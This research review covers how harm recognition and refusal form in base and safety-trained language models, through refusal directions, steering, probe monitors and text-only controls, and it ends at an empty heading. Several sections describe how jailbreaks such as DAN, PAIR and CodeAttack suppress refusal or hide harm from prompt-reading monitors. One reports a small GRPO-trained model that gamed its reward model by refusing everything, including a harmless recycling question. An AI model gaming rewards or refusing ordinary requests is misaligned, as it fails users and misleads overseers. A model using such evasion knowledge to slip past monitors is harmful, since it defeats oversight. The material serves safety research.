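Base models refuse some harmful requests before any fine-tuning, although in 2024 most researchers assumed that models learned to refuse only in fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. Both kinds of model refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were already using the distinction between harmful and harmless at least some of the time.

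In two of them, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, refusal seemed to work much as it does in the chat models. Adding a refusal direction to the base model's activations made it refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, whether the direction came from the base or the chat model. Removing the direction almost eliminated refusals. Chat training apparently strengthened a mechanism these base models already had.

Both models were trained after ChatGPT's release, so their pretraining data may have included its refusals. Kissane and colleagues therefore also tested LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half the harmful requests, but its refusals were blunt. When steered with its own direction, it often generated statements that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. Removing the direction did not stop the refusals. In Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, removal worked with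 Vicuna's own direction but not with LLaMA 1's. ChatGPT text in the later models' pretraining data would explain why they differ from LLaMA 1, but so would LLaMA 1 being a weaker model.

Refusal rates in base models also depend heavily on the prompt. In a follow-up check, Pythia, another older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests after a bare prompt and 100% when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant. This sensitivity may explain why an OLMo base model almost never refused in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026).

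In that study, a direction that controls refusal was present after supervised fine-tuning. Removing it reduced refusals much more in later checkpoints, although the direction had barely changed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a larger change between a base model and its aligned version. The cosine between the aligned model's refusal direction and the closest thing to one in the base model was at most 0.155, so the two were at least 81 degrees apart. The cosine stayed about the same across 13 late-pretraining checkpoints, and repeated estimates of each direction agreed closely, so noise doesn't explain the gap. This suggests that post-training built the refusal direction almost from scratch.

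That conflicts with the results for Qwen and Gemma. The most likely explanation is that models differ, perhaps because some had more chatbot refusals in their pretraining data. In every model examined here, the harm signal forms during pretraining, but how much of the refusal mechanism also forms then varies from nearly all of it to nearly none.

Later updates do not necessarily overwrite what earlier safety training built. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that identifies new refusal directions at successive stages. In each of the three finished models, seven or eight of these directions were still reliably more active on harmful prompts than on benign ones. Depending on the model, four to six of the directions noticeably raised refusals when added individually to benign prompts.

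### Preference training as a measure of distance

There is also a theoretical reason to expect safety training to strengthen the signal. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that methods such as RLHF and DPO implicitly measure how different safe and harmful responses are, and that this pushes the model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts further apart.

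The argument starts with two distributions of prompts paired with responses: D⁺, in which the responses are the preferred ones, and D⁻, in which they are the rejected ones. An f-divergence measures how different they are:

D_f(D⁺‖D⁻) = average over D⁻ of *f*(*p*⁺/*p*⁻)

Here *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities of a pair under the two distributions, and *f* is a convex function with *f*(1) = 0, so identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Different choices of *f* give different divergences. Total variation, for example, uses *f*(*t*) = ½|*t* − 1|. Suppose that for a single harmful prompt, 95% of the preferred responses refuse and 5% comply, and the rejected responses have the opposite proportions. The total variation is then ½(|0.95 − 0.05| + |0.05 − 0.95|) = 0.9.

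The same number comes out of a search for the best way to score responses:

D_f(D⁺‖D⁻) = maximum over *T* of [average of *T* over D⁺ − average of *f*\*(*T*) over D⁻]

*T* gives every pair a score, and *f*\* is a function derived from *f* that sets the penalty for scoring rejected responses highly. For total variation, *T* must lie between −½ and ½, and *f*\*(*T*) is *T*. In the example, the best *T* gives refusals +½ and compliant answers −½. Its average is 0.45 on the preferred responses and −0.45 on the rejected ones, so the difference is again 0.9.

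Preference training does this search with the language model as the scorer. The score increases with β × Δ, where Δ is the rise in a response's log-probability since training began, which also appears in the DPO loss. Training looks for the weights whose scores best separate preferred from rejected responses, and at the optimum the loss equals minus the divergence, apart from constants. According to Haldar and colleagues, two relatives of DPO also fit this pattern, with KTO corresponding to total variation and BCO to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, while DPO has a divergence of its own.

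The argument so far concerns responses, and extending it to prompts depends on the data. In a compliance–refusal dataset, the preferred response is a refusal for a harmful prompt and an answer for a harmless one. To score both correctly, a model has to raise the probability of refusing harmful prompts and lower it for harmless ones, so the type of prompt can be inferred from the direction of the change. Haldar and colleagues conclude that the model is implicitly classifying prompts by safety. Ordinary preference data often pairs a harmless prompt with two compliant answers, one better than the other, and so provides less contrast. In their experiments, compliance–refusal data separated harmful from harmless prompts more than ordinary preference data did.

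The proof concerns the probabilities of responses when training has fully succeeded. It doesn't establish where in the network the representations of the two kinds of prompt diverge, and it doesn't require the middle layers, which many monitors read, to change. But if the model begins its replies to one group with "I'm sorry" and to the other with "Sure", the final-layer activations of the two groups must differ, because the next-token scores are computed directly from them.

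### Separation before and after alignment

A follow-up paper measured the effect. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, trained base versions of Qwen2.5 to be safe using many different methods. They took the final-layer activation of each prompt's last token, applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and calculated the Bhattacharyya distance between the safe and harmful clusters. For two distributions *p* and *q* this distance is

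D_B = −ln ∫ √(*p*(*h*) *q*(*h*)) d*h*

It is zero when the distributions coincide and grows without limit as their overlap shrinks. If both are bell curves of the same shape, with centres *d* standard deviations apart, it equals *d*²/8.

Some of the methods learn from stored pairs of good and bad responses ("off-policy" training), while others learn from responses the model writes during training ("on-policy"). GRPO, a common on-policy method, samples several responses to each prompt, has a reward model score them, and makes the above-average ones more likely. The new method, f-GRPO, replaces GRPO's update with one based on an f-divergence, and a hybrid method also trains on stored pairs. The table also gives the share of harmful prompts from the SALAD benchmark that succeeded against the larger model. Ranges cover six choices of divergence.

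| Training | Separation, 7B | SALAD attack success, 7B | Separation, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.48 | not reported | 1.16 |
| DPO, stored pairs | 5.77 | 78.9% | 2.95 |
| BCO, stored labels | 8.53 | 45.0% | 9.36 |
| f-divergence, stored pairs | 8.29–17.33 | 8.8–56.5% | 11.61–22.11 |
| Hybrid | 9.74–18.04 | 4.8–52.5% | 10.96–20.08 |
| f-GRPO, on-policy only | 4.02–6.44 | 17.0–87.6% | 3.39–5.75 |
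| GRPO, on-policy only | 4.62 | 66.5% | 0.66 |

Every method increased the separation in the 7B model rather than erasing it, but on-policy training increased it much less. This is probably in part because the stored pairs label which prompts to refuse, while the on-policy methods had only a general-purpose reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. In theory, f-GRPO also separates responses with above-average rewards from those with below-average rewards, a division that need not match the one between safe and harmful prompts. The comparison changes both the source of the feedback and the source of the responses, so it can't show that on-policy training itself causes the smaller increase.

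In the 1.5B model, GRPO reduced the separation from 1.16 to 0.66. This model had learned to exploit its reward model by refusing everything. Asked how recycling could reduce someone's carbon footprint, it replied that it could not give guidance that violates human rights. (The paper also gives it an attack success rate of 97% on SALAD, which is hard to square with blanket refusal. Perhaps the scoring did not recognise its odd refusals.)

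### Better recognition, or just refusal?

The separation probably grew mostly because the aligned models now refuse one group of prompts and answer the other. Some of the growth could also come from the models recognising harm better.

Haldar and colleagues measured the separation at the last token of the prompt, in the last layer, where a model that is about to refuse has to differ from one that is about to answer. Principal component analysis strengthens the effect because it picks out the directions with the most variation, and in a model trained to refuse, these are likely to include the one that separates refusing from answering. A base model could represent harm well along a direction with less variation, and a plot of the largest components would still show the two groups overlapping.

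There was also little room for recognition to improve. If the clusters were bell curves of the same shape, the 7B base model's distance of 2.48 would put their centres about 4.5 standard deviations apart, and a probe could reach an AUROC above 0.999. Real clusters are less tidy, but the calculation shows that an increase from 2.48 to 18 need not make a monitor noticeably better at ranking prompts. Consistent with this, the AUROCs of the refit probes in the previous section changed only slightly between base and instruction-tuned models.

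The distance also depends on how tightly each cluster is packed. Maruyama and Pace found that the harmful and harmless clusters in OLMo 3 both contracted sharply during pretraining, and they note that this alone can make classes easier to separate. Refusal training might have a similar effect if it leads a model to treat every harmful prompt the same way.

The small GRPO model, which refuses everything, is the most informative case. Its distance between harmful and harmless prompts shrank, as expected if the distance measures the difference between refusing and answering, because the model no longer chooses between them. If the distance measured recognition of harm, it could have stayed large. But GRPO might instead have damaged the model's ability to recognise harm, and only a probe refit at earlier layers could rule that out.

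Haldar and colleagues found that, across training methods, models with more separation tended to resist attacks better, but separation does not reliably predict safety. In the 7B results, the DPO model had a separation of 5.77 and let through 78.9% of the SALAD prompts, while a model trained with one version of f-GRPO had a separation of 6.31 and let through 17.0%.

Training may still have improved the model's recognition of harm somewhat. Tsatsos's probes did better after instruction tuning on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, but they could also have been detecting that the model was preparing to refuse. Testing harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses could settle this, but the Qwen measurements sort prompts only by whether they are harmful.

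## Experiments that separate recognising harm from refusing it

A probe on a chat model may detect the coming refusal as well as the recognition of harm, but interventions can separate the two. Researchers change part of the model, such as an activation or a layer, and check whether this changes its judgement of whether a request is harmful, its response to the request, or both. Most of these experiments fit the view that safety training mainly changes how a model uses a harm signal it already has, though few compare the same model before and after safety training.

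### Two results from 2024

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they computed it by subtracting the mean activation on a set of harmless instructions from the mean on a small set of harmful ones. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers then often used this direction to measure harmfulness, although it could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

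Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied what happens to an unwanted behaviour when training suppresses it. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small and by then old model, write less toxic text. Each layer of the model contains a block called an MLP, which adds this sum to the residual stream:

MLP(*h*) = Σ *g*(*h*·*k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

The keys *k*ᵢ and values *v*ᵢ are lists of numbers stored in the weights. The function *g* leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and brings most negative ones close to zero. A value vector therefore has an effect only when the activation *h* matches its key. Lee and colleagues found several value vectors that push the model towards insults and obscenities.

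After DPO training, the average toxicity score of the model's replies to provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic value vectors were still there, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. Many tiny weight changes had added up to a shift in *h* away from the toxic keys. For example, if *h*·*k* falls from 2 to −0.5, the multiple of the toxic vector that the block adds falls from 1.95 to −0.15.

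Most of the shift came from value vectors in earlier layers, which had themselves moved in the opposite direction. They still produced the shift because most are inactive on any given prompt, and an inactive vector is multiplied by a slightly negative number, like the −0.15 above, which reverses its contribution.

When Lee and colleagues made just seven toxic keys more sensitive, toxicity returned to 0.458. This result is stronger evidence than the cosine similarity, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour substantially while leaving its weights almost parallel to the old ones.

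The result is more reassuring about erasure than about drift. The shift occurred in the residual stream, which probes read, so it could change an old probe's scores even though the toxic vectors hadn't moved. The experiment also concerns what a model writes next. GPT-2 didn't refuse requests, so the experiment couldn't separate refusing a harmful request from recognising one.

### Two tokens near the end of a prompt

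To separate recognising harm from refusing it, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered and harmless requests that the models refused. None of the requests used jailbreaks.

Developers wrap a user's request in a chat template, which adds a few closing tokens after the request to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. Both can draw on everything the user wrote. The researchers chose these two positions because the models' refusals partly depended on the closing tokens, which suggested that the decision to refuse might form there.

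At each position, they averaged the model's activations for harmful requests it refused and, separately, for harmless requests it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for requests the model handled wrongly.

| Model's mistake | Last token of the request | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a harmful request | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
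| Refuses a harmless request | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether it was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring tokens, but only activations at the last token of the request grouped both kinds of mistake (accepting harmful requests and refusing harmless ones) by harm in all three models.

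This is a problem for monitors because researchers usually read the last token of the prompt, where a monitor may partly detect that the model is about to refuse. It would then tend to miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the most important ones to catch.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible explanation for the pattern at the end of the prompt. The activations there could still represent harmfulness, and the model could answer a harmful request because they wrongly represent it as harmless. Grouping activations can't rule this out, so Zhao and colleagues turned to steering.

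### Steering along each direction

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. They report that the cosine between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the models refuse it, so refusals alone could not show whether the directions do different things.

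The next test, called reply inversion, reverses the usual link between harm and refusal by pairing harmful requests with an agreeable word and harmless ones with a refusing word. The prompt describes what a user wants and asks the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

The model replied "No" when asked whether a user's request to make a cake was harmful. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. When asked the same question about a request to make a bomb, the model replied "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed this reply to "No".

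Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges a request, while the refusal direction mostly produces words of refusal without changing that judgement. The experiment supports the claim about harmfulness well, because a direction that only caused refusals would not make a model say "Certainly".

The claim about refusal is less secure, because in this test "No" is both a way to refuse and the answer for a harmless request. The cake reply would stay at "No" whether the refusal direction left the model's judgement of harm unchanged or pushed the model to say no to everything. The bomb reply did change to "No". A direction that causes refusals seems unlikely to also make a model consider bombs harmless, so it probably changed the reply without changing the judgement. But the reply was the only measure of the judgement, and the refusal direction distorts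 the reply. Reading the harm signal with a probe while steering along the refusal direction would be a cleaner check.

All of these models had already been through safety training, so the experiment cannot show which signal the training created. Probes fitted to base models provide some of the missing evidence, since they detect harm about as well as probes fitted to chat models. Zhao and colleagues also report that the harmfulness signal changed little when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. The simplest explanation is that models already represent harm before safety training, and the training links refusal to that representation.

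### Signals for particular kinds of harm

A model's internal signal for "harm" may be several overlapping signals. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tested this with 11 categories of harm in chat versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For each category, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts with nearly the same wording but different intent. In one pair, both prompts ask for a plan to grow a crop in a hidden indoor operation, but the crop is illegal cannabis in one and heirloom tomatoes in the other.

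Park and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction for each category at the last token of the request, and a general direction from pairs from all categories. They then removed the general part from each category's direction, using the same subtraction Llorente-Saguer used to delete a direction from activations. The remainder is at right angles to the general direction, so it might represent only the topic. To test this, they added each remainder to the activations for harmless requests and used the reply-inversion question.

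The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made all three models label many harmless requests as harmful. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and those for the other five categories, which include malware and fraud, had little or none. The order of the categories by effect size was nearly the same in all three models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

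The effects on refusal were less consistent across models, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.80. In Qwen2.5, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of harmless requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised harmful judgements by only 5.1 points and produced 7.1% refusals. The difference between the two refusal rates means little, because with about 100 prompts it amounts to six prompts. The gap between 60.6 points and 1.0% is far too large to be chance, and it appeared even though the refusal test applied the steering to more tokens. Part of this gap may arise because steering changes the answer to a direct question about harm more easily than it changes a decision to refuse.

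A monitor that reads a single harmfulness direction can therefore miss part of the signal for some categories. Safety training could in principle weaken the signal specific to one category while leaving the general harm signal readable, and the average AUROC might barely change.

Park and colleagues also found that most remainders increased the general harm signal in later layers, more than random directions at right angles to it did. A remainder contains none of this signal at the layer where they added it, so later layers must have converted the remainder into the signal. This limits what anyone can learn by deleting a direction at one layer, because later layers may be able to rebuild the signal from what is left, even if no linear probe can read harm at that layer.

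### What steering can and cannot prove

Steering shows that moving activations along a direction is enough to change what the model does, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. Steering strongly can push activations into regions that no ordinary prompt reaches, where the model's behaviour may be a poor guide to how it handles real requests. Steering by the same amount along random directions helps to test whether any large disturbance would have the same effect.

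Steering also does not establish what a direction represents. As a check on a harmfulness direction, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that adding it made a model refuse harmless questions. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, adding the refusal direction has the same effect, so this check cannot distinguish harmfulness from refusal. The reply-inversion test is better because harm and refusal have opposite effects on the reply, but it still reveals the model's judgement only through what the model says.

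Steering experiments don't measure how well a monitor would work. Steering along a direction can reliably control behaviour, yet a monitor that reads the same direction may catch few harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate if many benign prompts also score highly along it. A probe may also detect harmful prompts well by reading a by-product of the model's recognition of harm that doesn't influence its answer.

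### What jailbreaks suppress

Jailbreaks provide a more natural test because they change only the prompt. Zhao and colleagues examined several types, including adversarial suffixes (strings of odd characters appended to a request), persuasion and ready-made templates. Overall, the jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them. Zhao and colleagues proposed a monitor, Latent Guard, that relies on the harmfulness signal, though others dispute how well it works.

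*Understanding Jailbreak Success* measured how far jailbreaks moved activations away from its harmfulness direction. The shift was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. That direction may partly represent refusal, so the shift may overstate how much of the harm signal was lost.

*HARC* (2026) measures harm and refusal separately, while the model reads the prompt and while it answers. It compares DAN, a role-play prompt, with PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task.

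| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Intact | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Reversed | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

DAN fits Zhao and colleagues' account well, since the model still registers the harm but does not refuse. PAIR and CodeAttack show that an attack can also hide harm from a monitor that reads only the prompt. During the answer, the signals for DAN and PAIR looked like those for ordinary harmful text. *HARC* attributes the attacks' success to this timing, because by then the model has already committed to answering. A monitor could still cut the answer off at that point, although CodeAttack would be harder to catch.

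With PAIR, the refusal signal was active before the answer began, but the model complied anyway, so a strong refusal signal in the prompt is evidently not always enough to produce a refusal. Repeated rewriting can make a request look innocent, so the reversed harm signal may accurately reflect the new wording.

### Refusals lost late in processing

Models can also lose a refusal without any attack. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether such a model would refuse, then applied it to each token from the start of the prompt to the end of the working.

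In models with weak safety training, the refusal score rose and levelled off at about the same level as in safer models, then fell sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed ones that end the reasoning. Safer models, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the less safe models answer at once, the score dropped less and the models refused more often.

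They take the plateau as evidence that the models recognise harm and later fail to act on it. The probe itself cannot show this, because its examples of refusal came from AdvBench's harmful requests and its normal answers from ordinary chats, so harm and refusal always occurred together in its training data. The probe was also fitted to final tokens, so a score in the middle of a chain of reasoning may not mean the same thing.

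Their interventions are more informative. A small number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, were lowering the refusal score at the end of the models' reasoning. Switching off the 3% of heads with the strongest effect reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. The models therefore had a tendency to refuse that these heads were suppressing.

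Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on 700 examples, chosen from about 40,000 safety examples because the refusal score dropped most on them. This reduced the rate of successful attacks on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0% in a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 31.2% to 3.0% in one with 7 billion. Training on the full dataset reduced the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%. These results are consistent with the training mostly reconnecting a signal the models already had, though 700 examples might also be enough to teach a model a new, fairly crude rule.

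Switching off attention heads can damage unrelated abilities, because the same activations serve many purposes. Other parts of the network can also compensate for a missing component, so a behaviour that survives the component's removal may still have depended on it before.

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) found a gap between recognising harm and refusing it in models that skip layers to save computation. One such model, FlexiDepth, is built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and can skip any of the last 16 of its 32 layers. On prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of direct and disguised harmful requests, FlexiDepth gave harmful answers 41.67% of the time, compared with 8.33% for the original model.

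Running all the layers while FlexiDepth read the prompt cut the rate of harmful answers to 9.6%. Running them only while it wrote the answer left the rate at 36.4%, so skipping layers did most of its damage before the model began to answer. Some of the drop to 9.6% came from refusing more prompts in general, since refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 12.0% to 27.6%. When all the layers ran throughout, refusals of harmless prompts fell to 7.2% and harmful answers to 7.6%.

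Li and Harris trained a probe at each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the last token of the prompt. The layer-16 probe had an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 were classified as harmful by the layer-20 probe but still received a harmful answer.

To test what the later layers contribute, researchers kept the prompt fixed and changed whether the model ran or skipped a single layer while reading it. In one example, the model refused to write a fake news report about a disaster when a later layer ran, but wrote it when that layer was skipped. The layer-16 probe gave the same strong indication of harm in both cases, because a later layer can't change what an earlier one has already computed for the same prompt.

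Such reversals were rare. Skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and running one layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change. The experiment shows that a readable harm signal does not guarantee a refusal, but a single late layer usually makes no difference to whether the model refuses.

Li and Harris also took the layer-16 activation at the last token of a request for a tutorial on exploiting authentication flaws and put it into a request for a tutorial on repairing them. The model first said that it couldn't provide tutorials, then outlined the repairs anyway. A random activation of the same size did not have this effect. This is only one pair of prompts, but the transplanted activation seems to have carried a tendency to refuse without changing the task. Zhao and colleagues also found a refusal signal at the end of the prompt,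 so the layer-16 probe may be detecting some of that tendency along with harm.

### Exchanging parts between base and trained models

Researchers can find out what training changed by swapping parts between a model and its earlier version. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this for a different judgement, whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The study covers six base models and their post-trained versions, which have been through instruction tuning and any preference training.

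Probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Laubrock measured the answers with *d*′, the distance they put between the two kinds of text, in standard deviations. Zero means the answers are no better than guessing, and a negative value means the order is reversed. Post-training lowered *d*′ by an average of 0.34, so the models became worse at reporting a difference that probes could detect.

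Two of the models had public checkpoints from each stage of training, and in both the change came during supervised fine-tuning. To locate it, Laubrock first used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. The results pointed to weights in the early layers. Laubrock also used activation patching, which copies activations between checkpoints at chosen tokens. From the middle layers onwards, copying activations at the tokens after the text transferred the change in the answers, but copying them at the text's own tokens did not. In earlier layers, the text's own activations contributed in one of the two models.

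These results are compatible because early layers also process the question that follows the text. Changing those layers' weights can alter which information from the text reaches the question's tokens, even if the activations at the text's own tokens still carry the same information.

Post-training had the opposite effect on a second task, judging whether statements were true when some contained a negation. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this. By the middle layers, the correction was again in the tokens after the statement. In earlier layers, the statement's own activations contributed in all four models that Laubrock traced, strongly in one.

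Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements about news articles to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages. Probe results on the texts themselves changed little. A small amount of training can therefore change a model's answers, even for the worse, while the underlying signal stays readable.

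These changes probably occur in the same places for harm, because the locations match what Zhao and colleagues found in chat models. In those models, information about the content was readable at the content's own tokens, and the response formed at the tokens after it. If safety training works the same way, a probe trained before it should stay accurate longer when it reads the request than when it reads the end of the prompt.

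The size and direction of the effect do not carry over to safety training. Little in ordinary post-training would change how a model represents authorship, whereas safety training directly rewards different responses to harmful and harmless requests, so it could change the representation of the request much more. Laubrock also asked the models an explicit question each time, while a model refuses without being asked whether the request is harmful. Repeating the exchange of activations between OLMo 3's public checkpoints with harmful requests, and measuring refusals, would test the idea directly.

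## Whether a probe reads intent or wording

Most of the evidence that a harm signal survives safety training comes from probes that still work afterwards. But the scores for the untrained OLMo 3 model showed that a probe can be fairly accurate using wording alone. Such a probe could keep working even on a model that had stopped distinguishing harmful aims from harmless ones.

### What a classifier can learn from words alone

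The simplest control is a text-only classifier, which counts the words in each prompt without using the model's activations. If it does as well as a probe on the same prompts, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the model recognises harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran this comparison on chat versions of Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. On prompts from the datasets used in training, the probes were over 98% accurate. Classifiers based only on counts of words or short runs of words were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%.

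Public safety datasets are often easy to classify from wording alone. Wu and Wei collected 26 of them and could score a text-only classifier on 14, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00. Probes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached at least 0.90 on seven of those 14 after training on 32 labelled examples. On such datasets, a model could lose much of its ability to recognise harm before a probe's score fell noticeably.

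On XSTest, which is harder, Tsatsos's probes on four base models beat the best text-only classifier (AUROC 0.728) by an average of 0.18. The average advantage shrank to 0.10 on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. Without retraining, the text-only classifier scored 0.640 on OR-Bench, and the probes scored 0.669, 0.702, 0.747 and 0.840. The lowest probe score, for Llama-3.1-8B, is within the margin of error of the text-only result.

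At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. They evidently respond in part to how harmful a prompt sounds.

Another control replaces the harm label with an unrelated one, such as whether the prompt begins with "How". A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred training prompts, so a good fit means little by itself. If the probe also predicts the unrelated label on new prompts, its success with harm is less remarkable. Tsatsos used 38 control labels to compare how directions change between models, and found that the harmfulness direction rotates about as much as directions unrelated to harm.

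### A minimal pair, worked through

A stricter control uses minimal pairs, in which two examples share most of their words but have different labels. Wu and Wei built six datasets of such pairs, with up to a million labels each. The datasets cover false statements, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads).

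One pair began as a public request about making counterfeit money. Anthropic's model Claude rewrote it as "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home". The harmless twin has "stage money" in place of "twenty pound".

A word-counting classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The ten shared words contribute equally to both requests, so the harmful request's score minus the harmless one's is

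weight(twenty) + weight(pound) − weight(stage) − weight(money)

Suppose the classifier learned from ordinary harmful requests, in which "money" often appears in questions about fraud. It might give "money" a weight of 0.6 and the other three words a weight of zero. The difference is then −0.6, so the harmless request gets the higher score. The other request is harmful because it combines a printer, passable notes and real currency. A language model can combine these words in its activations, and a probe may be able to read the result.

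A classifier trained on many such pairs could still learn a shortcut. "Stage money" is also on the harmless side of another of Wu and Wei's pairs, about paper that resembles a real banknote. If "stage" often appeared on the harmless side, the classifier might learn a weight of −1.2 for it. The difference would then be +0.6, so the classifier would rank the first pair correctly without representing counterfeiting.

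Wu and Wei therefore kept a running count of words that appeared on only one side of a pair. Once a word's imbalance reached 30 pairs, later pairs were supposed to use it on the other side. This worked only partly. In a collection of about 523,000 pairs, those with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered those with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. Further editing reduced this gap to 7,377. The median pair also changes seven words, more than the counterfeiting example suggests.

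Some of the other datasets limit shortcuts by design. Each policy pair shows the same content next to two different rules, and the content breaks only one of them, so a probe cannot infer the label from how harmful the content is. In the jailbreak dataset, a fifth of the requests are encoded, for example with numbers in place of letters.

Probes made fewer ranking errors on larger models in all six tasks and all five model families. A text-only classifier cannot improve with model size, because the text is the same for every model. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more numbers to use, but the trend suggests that the probes use something the models compute from the words.

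### Same topic, different intent

A probe trained on easy data may never learn the distinction that minimal pairs test. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) fitted probes to five instruction-tuned models, using almost the same recipe as Llorente-Saguer's mean-difference probes, and tested them on 450 matched pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one is for something harmful and the other is for legitimate work such as analysis or moderation.

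The table shows AUROCs for the main set of 70 pairs. The text-only row covers classifiers that count words or short strings of characters. "Ordinary prompts" means AdvBench and Alpaca in training, and AdvBench and XSTest's safe prompts in testing.

| Classifier | Trained and tested on ordinary prompts | Trained on ordinary prompts, tested on matched pairs | Trained and tested on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
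| Activation probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 0.980–0.995 (three models) |
| Text only | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 | 0.954–0.955 |

Probes trained on ordinary prompts did much worse on matched pairs, although they kept some advantage over text. At thresholds meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. At the same thresholds, they flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, so a low false-alarm rate on XSTest is weak evidence that a probe won't flag a security researcher's harmless questions.

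Training the probe on matched pairs almost fixed its ranking, so the activations did contain the distinction between harmful and legitimate requests. But text-only classifiers then did well too, probably because the two kinds of request tend to use different verbs even when the topic is the same.

A better test avoids training on the pairs. Schwarz fitted another kind of probe to about 3,000 separate requests from 43 categories, correcting for directions along which activations vary a lot anyway. In the three models tested, the probes had AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 on the main set and scored the harmful request higher in every pair. Two of these models were abliterated, so probes can read a fairly fine distinction between harmful and legitimate requests even in models whose refusals someone has removed. Setting a threshold remained difficult, as thresholds chosen on the separate requests flagged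 13% to 26% of the harmless requests in the pairs.

Wang and colleagues had earlier tried a cruder version of matching. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Their probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o also rephrased them, the false-alarm rate on prompts derived from AdvBench and HarmBench fell to at most about 17%. The probes had apparently learned the typical form of a harmful request.

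Wang and colleagues conclude that probing itself leads to superficial detectors, but Schwarz's results suggest that the training data is the larger cause. A probe trained to distinguish AdvBench from Alpaca can succeed by detecting the form of the request, and its training does not penalise it for flagging a harmless question about bread in the same form.

### Unfamiliar requests

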